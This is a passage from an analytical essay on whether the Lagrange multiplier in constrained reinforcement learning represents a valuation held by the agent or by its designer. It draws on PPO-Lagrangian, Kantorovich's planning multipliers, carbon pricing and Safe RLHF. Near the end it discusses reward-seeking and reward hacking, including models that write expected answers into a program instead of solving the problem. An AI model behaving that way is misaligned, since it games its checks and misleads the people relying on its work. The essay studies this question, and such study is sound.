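| Circle | 10 | 1.07 | 25 | 0.80 |
| Goal | 10 | 4.67 | 25 | 2.31 |
| Button | 10 | 7.95 | 25 | 4.33 |
| Push | 10 | 2.24 | 25 | 0.73 |
| Hopper | 25 | 1.11 | 400 | 0.07 |
| Walker2d | 25 | 1.19 | 400 | 0.53 |
| HalfCheetah | 25 | 1.70 | 400 | 0.79 |
| Ant | 25 | 1.28 | 400 | 0.61 |

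Spoor and colleagues conclude that the right multiplier depends heavily on both the task and the limit. This is well supported as practical advice. At a limit of 25, Button needs a multiplier about six times as large as Push does, and an engineer would have no reason to expect that from the descriptions of the two tasks. The multiplier is lower at the looser limit in all eight tasks, but this is less informative than it looks, because a heavier weight on cost generally produces a policy with less cost, so a multiplier chosen to reach a higher cost will be smaller.

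These numbers are not shadow prices, because Spoor and colleagues used the β adjustment. On Walker2d, one adaptive rule reached a return of 3,128 at a cost of 23 under the limit of 25, and the other reached 4,089 at a cost of 418 under the limit of 400. Return therefore rose by about 2.4 per unit of cost, and a concave frontier must be at least that steep at its low-cost end, where the selected multiplier was 1.19. The 2.4 is rough because returns varied a good deal between runs, but there is no reason to expect it to match the multiplier.

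With exact gradients and complete training, the adjustment would have pushed every number in the table toward 1. The numbers probably differ from 1 because the program estimates gradients from noisy samples, averages β over time and stops after a fixed number of steps. The slopes of the estimated frontiers are therefore better evidence than the table of how shadow prices vary. The table mostly shows which settings work in this software.

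Multipliers chosen in one project carry over poorly to another. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also needed fixed multipliers for several tasks. For each task, it used the multiplier with the fewest violations among those that did not clearly reduce return. This gave 1 for a point robot that must reach a goal and 10 for Ant. In the study by Spoor and colleagues, a similar goal task needed a larger multiplier than Ant did. The projects used different selection rules and software, so neither ordering is wrong, but neither is evidence of which robot has more reason to avoid cost.

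Even within one study, training with the selected multiplier did not always reproduce the intended policy. On Circle with a limit of 25, it gave an average cost of 4.75, less than a fifth of the limit. The policy was close to the estimated frontier, so it was efficient but far more cautious than the limit required. On Ant with the same limit, the selected multiplier gave an average return of −2,602, with a standard deviation of 6,697 across runs, so some runs must have failed badly. One adaptive rule reached an average return of 3,387 with very little variation, at a cost of 27.75, slightly over the limit. The other reached 3,332 at a cost of 18.6.

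Because β changes during training, a run with a fixed λ does not have a fixed penalty weight in units of reward. The failure of a fixed λ therefore doesn't show that an agent with a constant penalty weight cannot learn these tasks reliably. A weight held constant in units of reward might have done better or worse.

### Whether a valuation can change this much

The argument from instability starts from the idea that a valuation is a standing disposition. An agent that has one should keep it when the limit changes or when it moves to another building. λ* changes in both cases, so λ* is not a valuation. (Changes of units are irrelevant, since they only express the same rate differently.)

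An economist would object that ordinary marginal valuations change with circumstances too. *The Marshallian Consumer* (Biswas, 1977) discusses two examples from Alfred Marshall. An extra pound matters less to a person as she gets richer, and more to a poor family when the price of bread rises. Neither case requires a change in anyone's tastes. For example, if a person's benefit from her income is its logarithm, doubling her income halves the value to her of one more pound, because the same function is half as steep at the higher income.

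So the argument requires a further premise, that the changes in λ* do not come from a stable preference about cost. The definition of the constrained problem seems to provide it. Cost enters that definition only through the limit d. The only stable attitude to cost is therefore that any amount up to d is acceptable and any larger amount is not, which sets no rate of exchange between cost and reward.

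One can test the premise by looking for a preference that would produce the observed values of λ*. Suppose an agent ranks every combination of total return and total cost, and at each combination has one rate at which it would trade a little of one for the other. Put the robot in a second building, where the safe route returns 5.5 instead of 4, the middle route returns 8.5 instead of 10, and everything else is unchanged. Under a limit of 1, the best policy again splits trips evenly between these two routes, with a return of 7 and a cost of 1. These totals are the same as in the first building, so the agent's rate should be the same. But λ* is 3 in the first building and 1.5 in the second. No preference of this kind has λ* as its rate in both buildings, so the argument from instability succeeds in this case.

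A change in λ* does not exclude preferences with a sharp bend. Suppose an agent ignores cost up to 1 and deducts 5 for every unit above that. In both buildings it chooses a cost of exactly 1, because going further would gain at most 3 per unit and lose 5. Anyone watching it in these two buildings would think it was obeying a limit. But it would exceed 1 if each extra unit of cost gained more than 5. If the middle route returned 16, each extra unit would gain 6, and the agent would take that route on every trip. λ* was 3 and then 1.5 while the agent's deduction stayed at 5 per unit, so λ* can change even when the agent's willingness to break the limit does not.

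A defender of λ* can also make the more modest claim that it can be the value of being allowed one more unit of whatever the constraint limits, derived from a stable reward function and a stable limit. λ* would then resemble λ for the consumer in later textbooks, whom Biswas contrasts with Marshall's. The textbook consumer has a fixed amount to spend, and λ is the value to her of one more pound, which depends on prices and her budget. She wants the pound only for what it buys. This reply works, but it makes λ* a valuation of permission to spend time among pedestrians, while the worry about the warehouse robot concerned its attitude to the time itself. An optimal policy also doesn't establish that the robot holds even this valuation.

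A more basic weakness in the argument is that it compares different problems rather than one agent at different times. A robot trained in the original building might learn to give cost a weight of 3 and keep that weight after the zone widens, even though λ* would drop to 1.5. Two people who grew up in different towns may value quiet differently, but this does not show that neither values it. The instability of λ* does imply that if a trained agent gives cost a constant weight, that weight can equal λ* only in circumstances sufficiently like those of its training.

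A rate can also change over time and still belong to someone. In Biswas's account, Marshall's consumer begins the week with a set rate of exchange between money and satisfaction. She has no fixed budget and buys whatever is worth its price at that rate. At the end of the week, she compares her spending with her target, then raises the value she puts on money if she overspent or lowers it if she underspent. Biswas shows that her rate settles where her spending meets the target, provided that prices are stable, the target is constant and satisfaction grows ever more slowly with consumption.

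This is effectively dual ascent, with spending in place of cost and the target in place of the limit. The consumer's rate changes from week to week, but it is still hers because she uses it to decide what to buy. She also sets the target herself, based on what she has earned and what she expects to need, whereas the robot had no part in choosing the 60-second limit.

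## Whether the price belongs to whoever set the limit

The designer chose the robot's limit, and a choice can show what the chooser values. The warehouse manager's choice among three policies put the same bounds on how much she values a second as on λ*. If this inference works in general, λ* is the designer's valuation rather than the agent's.

### From the limit to the valuation

Suppose a designer has seen the whole frontier for the robot with three routes and picks a limit of 1. She could have loosened the limit slightly and gained 3 reward per unit of cost, but chose not to, so she thinks the extra cost is at least as bad as losing that reward. She also chose not to tighten it slightly, which would have lost 3 reward per unit of cost avoided, so she thinks the cost is no worse than that. At this limit, she therefore values avoiding a unit of cost at 3 reward, which is λ*.

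In symbols, let D(c) be the harm she sees in an expected cost of c, measured in units of return. She picks the d that makes P(d) − D(d) as large as possible. Where both curves are smooth, that happens when their slopes are equal:

P′(d) = D′(d).

The left side is λ* and the right side is her valuation. Her choice at a corner of the frontier would give only a range for her valuation there. If she had picked a limit of 2, that range would be 1 to 3.

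For example, her harm curve might be D(c) = 1.5c², so each unit of cost troubles her more than the last. For limits d up to 2, she maximizes 4 + 3d − 1.5d², which peaks at d = 1. Her marginal harm per unit of cost is 3 at that point, 6 at a cost of 2 and almost nothing near zero. A designer with one constant rate for all cost would have picked 0, 2 or 10, unless her rate made her indifferent over a range of limits, in which case she would have had no particular reason to pick 1.

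### What the inference requires

The designer's choice reveals the slope she believed in, which may differ from the true slope. If she thought the middle route returned 7 instead of 10, she would have expected to gain 1.5 per unit by loosening the limit. Setting the limit at 1 would then show a valuation of 1.5, although λ* is 3.

Finding the true slope takes a lot of computation. Spoor and colleagues used about 5,750 processor-core hours of training to estimate each frontier. A designer who sets a limit before training has no such frontier to consult, which helps explain the arbitrary limits that Spoor and colleagues describe.

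The manager must also be free to choose the limit. If she passes on a limit from a regulator, she hasn't revealed her own valuation. The regulator may have weighed safety against output, but if the regulator imposed 60 seconds on every warehouse in the country, each warehouse has its own λ*, and they can't all be the regulator's valuation of a second. If the regulator chose the limit that was best for all the warehouses together, and considered the harm the same in each, the regulator's valuation would equal the average of their multipliers, but the multiplier in any one warehouse could still be far from that average.

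Someone can know the frontier and choose a limit freely, but the price is hers only if she chose by weighing cost against return. Spoor and colleagues had seen their estimated frontiers and could recommend any limits they liked. They recommended 20 and 150 for the Circle task, and 5 and 400 for Ant, because they wanted other researchers to test algorithms both where the frontier is steep and where it is flatter. The slopes at those limits therefore do not show how much return they would give up to avoid a unit of cost.

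Limits that protect a right are a more serious case. If the designer thinks pedestrians are entitled to a certain level of safety, she will refuse to loosen the limit for a gain of 3 per unit, but she might also have refused 300. Her refusal shows only that 3 was not enough. Her failure to tighten the limit doesn't show that she values further safety at 3 or less, since she may think nobody is entitled to more. A legal limit often works the same way for the person who has to apply it.

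A round-number limit is less of a problem if the designer compared it with other round numbers. For the robot that chooses a speed, the best return under a limit of d is 8d − d². If its designer considered only whole-number limits and picked 1, she gave up the 5 in return that a limit of 2 would have added, and kept the 7 that a limit of 0 would have lost. Her valuation of a unit is roughly between 5 and 7, and λ* is 6. But if she picked 1 because it was the software's default, the same calculation would give a range that doesn't reflect her valuation.

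A designer's response to a change in the frontier can show whether she is weighing reward against harm. When the pedestrian zone widens, each unit of cost adds only 1.5 units of reward instead of 3. The designer with harm curve 1.5c² would cut the limit from 1 to 0.5, because exposing people to danger now achieves less. If she forgets, λ* falls to 1.5 while her own valuation at a cost of 1 is still 3, so the multiplier no longer reflects her valuation even if she chose the original limit carefully.

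### Kantorovich's valuations

Leonid Kantorovich, a Soviet mathematician, faced the question of whose values multipliers express when he proposed using them to plan an economy. In the late 1930s, engineers from the Plywood Trust asked him how to assign five kinds of wood to eight peeling machines to peel as much as possible in fixed proportions. Gardner (1990), in *L. V. Kantorovich*, calls the problem "value free" because it mentions no prices, costs or profits, though he presumes that some idea of value lay behind the proportions. Kantorovich solved it by giving each kind of wood a number, which he called a resolving multiplier. He adjusted the numbers until the machines could supply the required mix while each produced whatever was worth most at those numbers.

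Gardner illustrates this with two machines and two types of wood. The first machine can peel 10 units of either type. The second can peel 20 units of type 1 or 40 of type 2. The plan calls for equal amounts of each type. The machines can peel at most 20 units of each, with the first peeling only type 1 and the second splitting its time equally between the two types. Type 1's multiplier is twice as large as type 2's because the second machine gives up two units of type 2 for every extra unit of type 1.

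The planner would not trade at that ratio of 2, which describes what the second machine can do. If she gave up one unit of type 1 for two units of type 2, an even swap according to the multipliers, she would have 19 units of type 1 and 22 of type 2, enough for only 19 matched pairs. Gardner represents planners' preferences this way, counting only whichever output is scarcest relative to the plan. Someone with these preferences would refuse to give up a unit of either type for any amount of the other.

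The multipliers give a rate at which the planner should trade pairs for machine time. If type 2 has a multiplier of 1 and type 1 a multiplier of 2, a matched pair is worth 3 and the first machine's output is worth 20, or 6⅔ pairs. Without that machine, the second could make only 13⅓ pairs, so the planner would lose 6⅔. She should be willing to give up that many pairs to keep the machine, provided pairs are what she wants.

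Kantorovich later renamed the multipliers "objectively determined valuations", mainly for political reasons according to Gardner. "Objectively determined" was a defence against the charge that he had borrowed from subjective theories of value, and "valuations" kept the numbers distinct from value in Marx's sense. But Kantorovich was also making a substantive claim with the name. In his Nobel lecture, *Mathematics in Economics*, Kantorovich (1975) describes the valuations as "intrinsically determined for a given problem" and as showing how goods and resources can replace one another near the optimum. He thought they gave planners an objective way to calculate prices, including for resources such as land, water and forests, which Gardner says planners had treated as free.

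His critics denied that the numbers were values. Boldyrev and Düppe report in *Programming the USSR* that economists at Gosplan, the state planning committee, rejected his approach in 1954. They objected that it conflicted with the labour theory of value, since labour was only one of several factors in his equations, and that it required more information and computation than anyone could manage. At a conference in 1960, hardliners called such methods bourgeois economics in disguise.

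Kantorovich replied that his valuations were compatible with Marx. Marx had tied value to socially necessary labour time, a social norm he never quantified, and Kantorovich interpreted the norm as what an optimal plan would require. He added that only a socialist economy could be optimized on a national scale. Boldyrev and Düppe note that even people who knew him could not tell whether he believed this or was being tactful. Andrey Kolmogorov, a leading Soviet mathematician, argued in his defence that all problems of this type share the same mathematics, so a formal resemblance to Western theories of marginal utility did not compromise the Marxist approach.

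Kolmogorov's reply is convincing, but it also implies that the mathematics can't identify whose goal a plan serves. According to Boldyrev and Düppe, Kantorovich presented his valuations as representing the interests of society as a whole. But Katsenelinboigen (1986), drawing on fifteen years of work in the field, writes in *Mathematical Economics in the Soviet Union* that by the 1930s plans were obviously binding directives that had to express the current leaders' interests. At the time, that meant Stalin's aim of a militarily powerful Russia. A larger quota for tanks would tend to raise the multiplier on steel whether the public wanted the tanks or only Stalin did. "Objectively determined" is accurate once someone has fixed the goal, the resources and the technology, but that doesn't make the goal objective. Kantorovich himself acknowledged that choosing the right objective was difficult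 when a plan also had to suit consumers.

The valuations also leave out anything the problem doesn't include. Gardner retells the story of a railway-car plant in Leningrad that used Kantorovich's method to cut sheet metal and halved its scrap. Steel plants in the region depended on that scrap, and party officials summoned Kantorovich to answer an accusation of sabotage. The plant's problem treated scrap as waste and left out its value to the steel plants.

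We can infer what Soviet leaders cared about from their output targets only if they knew what they were giving up, and Gosplan had refused the method they could have used to find out. Gardner also points out that a plan that wastes resources has no resolving multipliers, so a real Soviet plan may have had none to attribute to anyone.

### Two ways to value a tonne of carbon

Governments that appraise policies often put a price on greenhouse gas emissions, and they can calculate it in two ways. A damage-based value is the estimated harm that one more tonne will do over the years it affects the climate. A target-based value is the cost of cutting the last tonne needed to meet a limit on emissions, which makes it the multiplier on that limit.

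Suppose a country can cut 10 million tonnes at £20 each, another 10 million at £60 and another 10 million at £150, and that each tonne emitted does £40 of damage. If the government decides to cut 15 million tonnes, the target-based value is £60. If it decides on 25 million, the value is £150. If a new technology lowers the cost of the second 10 million tonnes from £60 to £30 each, the value under the 15 million tonne target drops to £30. The damage-based value stays at £40 throughout, because none of these changes affects how much harm a tonne does.

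The two methods would agree if the government had set its target by comparing costs with damage. At the original costs, it would have made the cuts that cost £20 and stopped there. Any value from £20 to £60, including £40, fits a target of exactly 10 million tonnes. After the new technology arrived, the government would have doubled the target.

The British government, which already had legally binding emissions targets, switched from damage-based to target-based carbon values in 2009 and kept the target-based method when it revised the values in 2021. Such a change can alter the official price of a tonne of emissions even if nobody has changed their mind about the harm.

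In the example with a target of 15 million tonnes, a road scheme that adds 1,000 tonnes has £60,000 counted against it, because someone else must now cut 1,000 tonnes at £60 each. This is a sensible way to meet a target cheaply, but neither the official who does the calculation nor the legislators who adopted the target need think that avoiding a tonne is worth £60. The legislators may have followed scientific advice or a treaty, or believed they owed later generations a certain climate. The £60 is the legislators' valuation only if they compared the cost of the last cut with what they thought it was worth.

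A damage-based value is closer to D′, the designer's own view of the harm, and it can inform the choice of a limit because it does not presuppose one. It still doesn't measure what any particular person would pay. Analysts have to decide, among other things, how much weight to give harm that occurs decades from now, and a minister may use their estimate without agreeing with those decisions.

### Why the agent need not share the designer's valuation

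Suppose the designer of the robot with three routes set the limit of 1 correctly, so that λ* = 3 is her valuation at that limit. The training program receives only the limit, so her valuation can affect the robot only through that number. Another designer could copy the same limit from an old regulation without thinking about it. With the same simulator, algorithm and random numbers, the two designers would get identical robots. Whatever the first robot values, the second would value too, even though its limit was not based on a valuation.

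Kantorovich faced a similar problem with people. He wanted local managers to face prices that made it profitable to do what was best for the whole economy. In his lecture, he conceded that the authorities judged managers by actual prices instead, and that it was hard to give people a personal interest in carrying out decisions properly. Even a manager who responded perfectly to the right price of steel might have been thinking only of his bonus. The price could coordinate his work with the plan even if he didn't share the planners' reasons for wanting the steel.

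Even an agent that adopted λ* as its own rate would not have adopted the designer's valuation. In the earlier example, the designer's harm curve is 1.5c², and the second job is worth 4 but would raise the cost from 1 to 2. An agent with a fixed rate of 3 per unit of cost accepts the job, but the designer would turn it down because she counts the additional harm as 4.5.

Adopting her limit would not be enough either. When the pedestrian zone widens, she wants the cost to fall to 0.5. A fixed-limit agent would keep using its full allowance of 1, while the fixed-price agent would take the safe route on every trip, reducing the cost to zero. To do what she wants in both situations, the agent would need her whole harm curve, but her choice of limit shows the slope of that curve at only one point.

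## How training uses the multiplier, and what is left when it is removed

The designer's limit affects the robot only through training. In most methods, the training program uses λ every time it changes the robot's network, and the finished robot runs without λ. Whether the robot ends up with anything like a valuation depends on what those changes did to the network.

### One round of PPO-Lagrangian

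PPO-Lagrangian is a standard method for training an agent under a limit. It adds a multiplier to proximal policy optimization (PPO). PPO improves a policy in small steps by making actions that went better than expected more likely.

In each round, the robot works a batch of shifts with its current policy, while the program records every situation, action, reward and cost. Two further networks estimate how much reward and how much cost the robot can expect from each situation. The program compares these estimates with what happened and gives every action two scores. The reward advantage, A_R, is how much more reward followed the action than the robot usually gets from that situation. The cost advantage, A_C, is the same for cost. The program combines the two into

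(A_R − λA_C) / (1 + λ)

and changes the policy network's parameters so that actions with a positive total become more likely and actions with a negative total less likely.

Suppose the warehouse robot cut through the walking zone at a junction and, as a result, delivered 0.5 more parcels than usual with 2 more seconds of exposure. If λ is 0.15, the top line is 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2, and the robot becomes more likely to cut through next time. If λ is 0.3, the top line is 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1, and the robot becomes less likely to do so.

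The program also compares the average cost of the batch with the limit and sets

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C − d)),

where η is a step size. This is dual ascent. The maximum stops λ from becoming negative if the robot stays under the limit for a long time. The documentation of OmniSafe, a library of safe learning algorithms, warns that the method is sensitive to the starting value of λ and to η. If either is too large, the agent may earn little reward, and if they are too small, it may break the limit.

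λ therefore reaches the policy network only as a factor in a gradient. It is not one of the network's inputs. In OmniSafe's code, the program passes the recorded observations to the network, which returns the probabilities of the recorded actions, and λ enters the calculation only afterwards. A single change to the network doesn't identify λ either. Cutting through the zone when λ is 0.15 gives a combined score of 0.2/1.15, or about 0.17. An action that brought 0.17 more parcels at no extra cost, in a program with λ at zero, would have the same score.

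Even as a weight, λ is only approximate. PPO keeps its steps small by ignoring an action's reward advantage once the action's probability has moved far enough in the direction the advantage favours. OmniSafe's code applies this cut-off to reward but not to cost, so past the cut-off, cost has more influence on the network than a weight of λ would give it.

### The rule applied to three routes

The example of the robot with three routes shows what dual ascent does when everything else works perfectly. Suppose the limit is 1, η is 0.2, λ starts at 2.9, and the robot finds the policy with the highest Lagrangian in every round instead of improving gradually.

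| Round | λ | Safe | Middle | Fast | Policy | Cost | Next λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.9 | 6.9 | 7.1 | −8.1 | Always middle | 2 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 3.1 | 7.1 | 6.9 | −9.9 | Always safe | 0 | 2.9 |
| 3 | 2.9 | 6.9 | 7.1 | −8.1 | Always middle | 2 | 3.1 |

This continues indefinitely. The robot should take each of the two cheaper routes on half of its trips, but it never does.

Because the safe and middle routes tie at λ*, a smaller step size narrows the swings in λ but not in the policy. If η were 0.02 and λ started at 2.99, λ would alternate between 2.99 and 3.01, and the robot would still switch completely from one route to the other.

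A neural network changes more gradually than this. As Stooke and colleagues point out, training only partly optimizes the policy in each round, so λ can drift away from λ* even if it happens to start there. To see how, let x be the amount by which the robot's share of trips on the middle route exceeds one half, and let y be the amount by which λ exceeds 3. If the robot never takes the fast route, its Lagrangian simplifies to

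7 − 2xy.

Suppose λ is at its correct value of 3, but the robot takes the middle route too often. Its cost is over the limit, so λ rises and slowly moves the robot back towards the safe route. When the cost has fallen to the limit, λ is at its highest and furthest from 3, so the robot keeps moving towards the safe route and becomes too cautious. The cost is now under the limit, so λ falls, and it is back at 3 when the cost is furthest below the limit. The cycle then repeats in the other direction.

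*ReLOAD* (Moskovitz, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2023) discusses almost the same expression, xy, which one player tries to raise and the other to lower. If both players follow their gradients, they spiral away from the solution at any step size. In the robot's case, with a step size of 0.1 for both the policy and λ, their distance from the solution grows by about 2% each round, until the robot takes only one route and the policy cannot move any further.

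The same pattern appears in realistic simulations. When Stooke and colleagues trained a four-legged robot to press buttons without touching hazards, cost and λ oscillated throughout, a quarter of a cycle apart. Moskovitz and colleagues trained a simulated robot to walk while keeping its height under a limit. The average over several runs looked stable, but a single run swung between walking normally and lying on the ground.

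### The multiplier as a controller

Stooke and colleagues explain these oscillations by treating dual ascent as integral control, a method that sets its output by adding up past errors. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write out this sum in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*. As long as λ stays above zero, it equals its starting value plus the step size times the sum of all past differences between cost and limit. Two robots that now follow the same policy can therefore have different multipliers if one of them broke the limit more often in earlier rounds.

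Integral control reacts slowly because the sum stays high for a while after the error has gone. Engineers usually reduce this lag by adding a proportional term, which responds to the current error, and a derivative term, which responds to how fast the error is growing. With these additions, the multiplier becomes

λ = K_P × (current excess) + K_I × (sum of past excesses) + K_D × (latest increase in cost),

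with a floor of zero. The three constants are settings that the engineer chooses.

For example, suppose K_P is 1 and the robot's cost jumps from the limit to 5 units over it. The proportional term immediately adds 5 to λ. The frontier has not moved, so the shadow price of the limit is unchanged. The extra 5 is a reaction to the robot's recent behaviour, intended to change it quickly.

If training settles at the limit, the current excess and the latest increase are both zero, so only the sum, or integral term, contributes to λ. Stooke and colleagues keep this term because the other two cannot remove a steady violation. If the policy is also optimal and the gradients are not rescaled, λ is then a valid shadow price. Before training settles, λ can be far from any valid shadow price.

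In experiments, increasing the step size alone also reduced the oscillations, but it eventually lowered the robots' reward because λ swung between extremes. Adding the proportional term kept λ fairly steady, so the robots could improve their return in every round. Zhang and colleagues estimate every unmodelled influence on the cost, then set λ to cancel it. Early in training, they also replace the limit d with a temporary target that starts at the robot's current cost and falls smoothly to d. They report up to 74% fewer violations.

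λ in this system depends partly on how quickly the engineer chose to lower the temporary target, which is a fact about neither the warehouse nor the robot's preferences. During training, then, the control reading describes λ better than the price reading does.

### Making the final policy converge

Over each pair of rounds, the oscillating robot's average λ is 3, its average cost is 1 and its average return is 7, exactly as in the solution. Standard guarantees for dual ascent cover averages like these. A designer could use them by storing the policy from every round and choosing one at random before each shift.

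Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, explain that this is rare because storing every policy takes a lot of memory and any one of them may break the limit badly. Moskovitz and colleagues add that averaging the networks' parameters does not work either. Practitioners therefore deploy the final policy, although the guarantee doesn't cover it. For the three-route robot, that policy always takes the middle route if training stops after an odd number of rounds and always takes the safe route if it stops after an even number.

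Several newer methods make the final policy converge. Moskovitz and colleagues use optimistic updates, which double the current gradient and subtract the previous one. If cost was 3 over the limit in the last round and is 2 over now, λ rises as if cost were 1 over. In the example with step sizes of 0.1, the updates then spiral inward by about 2% a round instead of outward by 2%. The policy and λ both need optimistic updates, because using them for only one does not always work.

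Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023) prove in *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* that two methods converge. One is an optimistic method, and the other adds a bonus for random actions and a term that holds λ down. That term makes the robot settle slightly over the limit, by an amount proportional to λ. The designer can compensate by setting a slightly stricter limit.

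Lu and colleagues instead penalize the squared difference between cost and the limit, except when cost is far enough below the limit. With a penalty of half the squared difference and λ at 3, this removes the tie, because the safe and middle routes both score 6.5 while the half-and-half mixture, whose average cost is exactly 1, still scores 7. Lu and colleagues prove convergence for simple types of policy, and in tests with neural networks their method did about as well as PPO-Lagrangian.

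The squared penalty also changes the rate at which the robot trades reward for cost during training. The rate is 3 units of reward per extra unit of cost near a cost of 1, and 4 near a cost of 2. If the robot learned this trade-off, its rate would not be constant, even though λ had settled at λ*.

### What ships

Stooke and colleagues' algorithm returns only the policy's parameters. Engineers may also save λ and the two estimators so they can resume training, but the robot needs none of these to choose an action. Some older methods train a single estimator on reward and weighted cost combined, so λ influences everything it learns. That estimator isn't normally deployed with the robot either.

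What goes to the warehouse is a frozen policy, one that keeps its learned responses and re-solves nothing. If the manager cuts the limit from 60 seconds to 30, the robot carries on as before, because the limit was never one of its inputs. (A few systems do keep λ while they act.)

Soft actor-critic, a widely used algorithm for robot control, has a multiplier that many of its users may not recognize as one. The algorithm encourages an agent to keep its actions somewhat random so that it continues to explore. In the version with automatic tuning, the designer sets a minimum average randomness, and the multiplier, called the temperature, rises when the agent is too predictable and falls when it is more random than required. This is dual ascent on a constraint that sets a minimum instead of a maximum. The usual minimum is a rule of thumb based on how many numbers make up an action, so it probably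 doesn't reflect anyone's view of what randomness is worth.

After training, engineers often switch the randomness off and have the policy output its average action. During training, the temperature set the rate at which a robot would give up reward to be unpredictable. With the randomness off, the robot no longer gives up any. But the temperature may still have affected what it learned. A robot that trained with random steering errors may have learned to keep well away from ledges, and may still do so when it steers precisely.

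With language models, the cost can be closer to an ordinary moral concern. In Safe RLHF, which researchers at Peking University introduced in 2023, people compare pairs of a model's answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. One network learns to predict the helpfulness judgments and serves as the reward, and another learns to predict the harm judgments and serves as the cost. The training program then makes the language model as helpful as possible while keeping its expected cost under a limit, adjusting λ throughout.

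After training, the language model answers users' questions without using λ or the networks that predicted people's judgments. But training with λ at 5 would probably have produced a more cautious model than training with λ at 0.5, and that caution would remain after λ was removed.

### Whether absence settles the question

One argument against calling λ the agent's valuation is that the deployed agent doesn't contain it. A valuation belongs to an agent only if the agent holds it when choosing. λ has no current value once training stops, so the robot's choices in the warehouse cannot depend on one.

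This is a convincing argument against the claim that the robot consults λ. But the robot receives no reward in the warehouse either, and its policy network has no input for reward. If absence were enough to rule out a valuation, the robot could not value deliveries, and the same would be true of nearly everything agents are trained to do by this method. People can also keep dispositions after losing what produced them. Someone whose parents praised her for honesty may stay honest long after they have died.

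A defender of the argument could accept this consequence and say that reward was never the agent's valuation. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, defends a similar view in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), where he argues that reinforcement learning does not generally produce reward optimizers. He calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing its task to completing the task without reward. For example, an agent trained to get pizza would be a reward optimizer if it reliably chose the reward over the pizza.

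His reason is that reward works by changing the network. Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led to this, such as those for recognising litter and picking it up. If the robot later finds out what the button does, its training has not given it a reason to press the button. It may even have a reason not to, since pressing the button could change it into a robot that no longer cares about rubbish.

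Turner argues that selecting policies for high reward need not produce policies that aim for it. He points out that natural selection favoured organisms that passed on their genes, but people do not generally aim to pass on as many genes as possible. He also argues that selecting for reward selects just as strongly for whatever always accompanies it. If the goal in a maze is the only red object, for example, rewarding agents for reaching it equally favours those that look for red things.

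Turner's critics pointed out that some agents choose actions by predicting how much reward each would bring, so reward is plainly their target. This objection does not affect PPO-Lagrangian, because Turner limits his claim to methods such as PPO, which adjust a policy without building a model of the world. Others replied that even PPO can produce a policy that seeks reward, and that whether it does depends too much on the network and the task for a general answer. Some also thought he had overstated how many researchers made the mistake he was attacking.

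The reply about PPO is the most relevant here. Turner's account of how reward changes a network explains why a trained agent need not seek reward, but it doesn't rule out an agent that does. In 2022 he argued that an agent would not think about reward early enough in training for those thoughts to be strengthened. By 2025 he recognised that language models are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning starts. He now considers reward-seeking more likely, though he still expects that ordinary reinforcement learning will not produce it on its own.

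Turner also clarified that his original claim was only about agents that seek the reward signal itself. People often use "reward hacking" for any agent that gets high reward in an unintended way, such as a model that writes the expected answers into a program instead of solving the problem. He says that in nearly all observed cases, the agent isn't seeking the reward signal itself.

If Turner is right, a training objective doesn't automatically become the agent's goal, so one common inference about λ fails even before λ is removed. The program trained the robot on parcels minus 0.15 times seconds, but that doesn't show that the robot values a second at 0.15 of a parcel. Turner's view does allow the robot to end up caring about both deliveries and keeping clear of people. If it does, it may be disposed to give up some of one for the other at some rate, and the absence of λ from its software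 is not evidence either way.

### Whether a changing multiplier is different

A parcel earns one point throughout training, whereas λ may begin at zero, rise well past λ* and then oscillate. This difference might suggest that a robot could absorb the value of a parcel but not the value of a second of time, because that value kept changing.

This depends on the training run. If λ settles early, the network spends most of its training on an effectively fixed weighted reward, with the weight on cost as constant as the reward for a parcel. If λ is still swinging when training ends, the last changes to the network may reflect a weight well above or below λ*, and any rate the robot absorbs could be too high or too low.

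Differences in λ during training do not always affect the finished agent. For the robot that chooses a speed, with a limit of 1, training that converges ends at a speed of 1 and a λ of 6 whether λ started at 0 or 10. If the robot's policy consists only of its speed, the two finished robots are identical.

A network with many parameters can retain more of its history. Suppose the warehouse robot delivered to a loading bay only in the first weeks of training, when λ was close to zero, and learned to rush through it. If later rounds never sent the robot there and didn't happen to change its behavior there, it may still rush through the bay after becoming careful everywhere else. A changing λ could therefore leave one robot with different rates in different places. This counts against attributing λ* to the robot as a whole, but not against the possibility that it absorbed some rate.

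### How a network could absorb a rate

A network can learn little about a rate from the robot with three routes, because that robot faces the same choice on every trip. Suppose instead that on each trip a customer offers the robot one of four jobs, each equally often. The robot can see what the job is worth and what it would cost, and it can accept or decline. Its average cost per trip can be at most 0.75.

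| Job | Worth | Cost | Worth per unit of cost | Score at λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| B | 7 | 2 | 3.5 | 1 |
| C | 5 | 2 | 2.5 | −1 |
| D | 2 | 1 | 2 | −1 |

The best policy accepts A and B and declines C and D, which uses exactly the permitted cost. A network could learn this as four separate responses or as a general rule to accept any job worth more than about 3 per unit of cost. If it learned the rule, its parameters would together set the boundary between jobs it accepts and jobs it declines. The rate would be the position of that boundary, so the number 3 would not need to appear anywhere in the network.

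The boundary need not be at λ. Any multiplier between 2.5 and 3.5 favours the same four choices, so λ could drift within that range throughout training without making any other choice optimal. Any boundary in that range also produces those four choices. Suppose a customer offers the finished robot a job worth 10 at a cost of 3, or 3.33 per unit of cost. A robot with its boundary at 3 accepts the job and one with its boundary at 3.4 declines it, although both may have come from training runs that ended with λ at 3. Training on a wider variety of jobs would narrow the range, because more of them would fall close to the boundary.

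If the mix of jobs changed after training, either robot would behave more like a fixed-price agent than a fixed-limit agent. For example, if customers stopped offering C and D and offered A and B equally often, the robot would accept every job, and its average cost would double to 1.5, which is over the limit. This would happen whether the robot had learned a general rule or only four separate responses, so exceeding the limit in this way would not by itself show that it had learned a rate.

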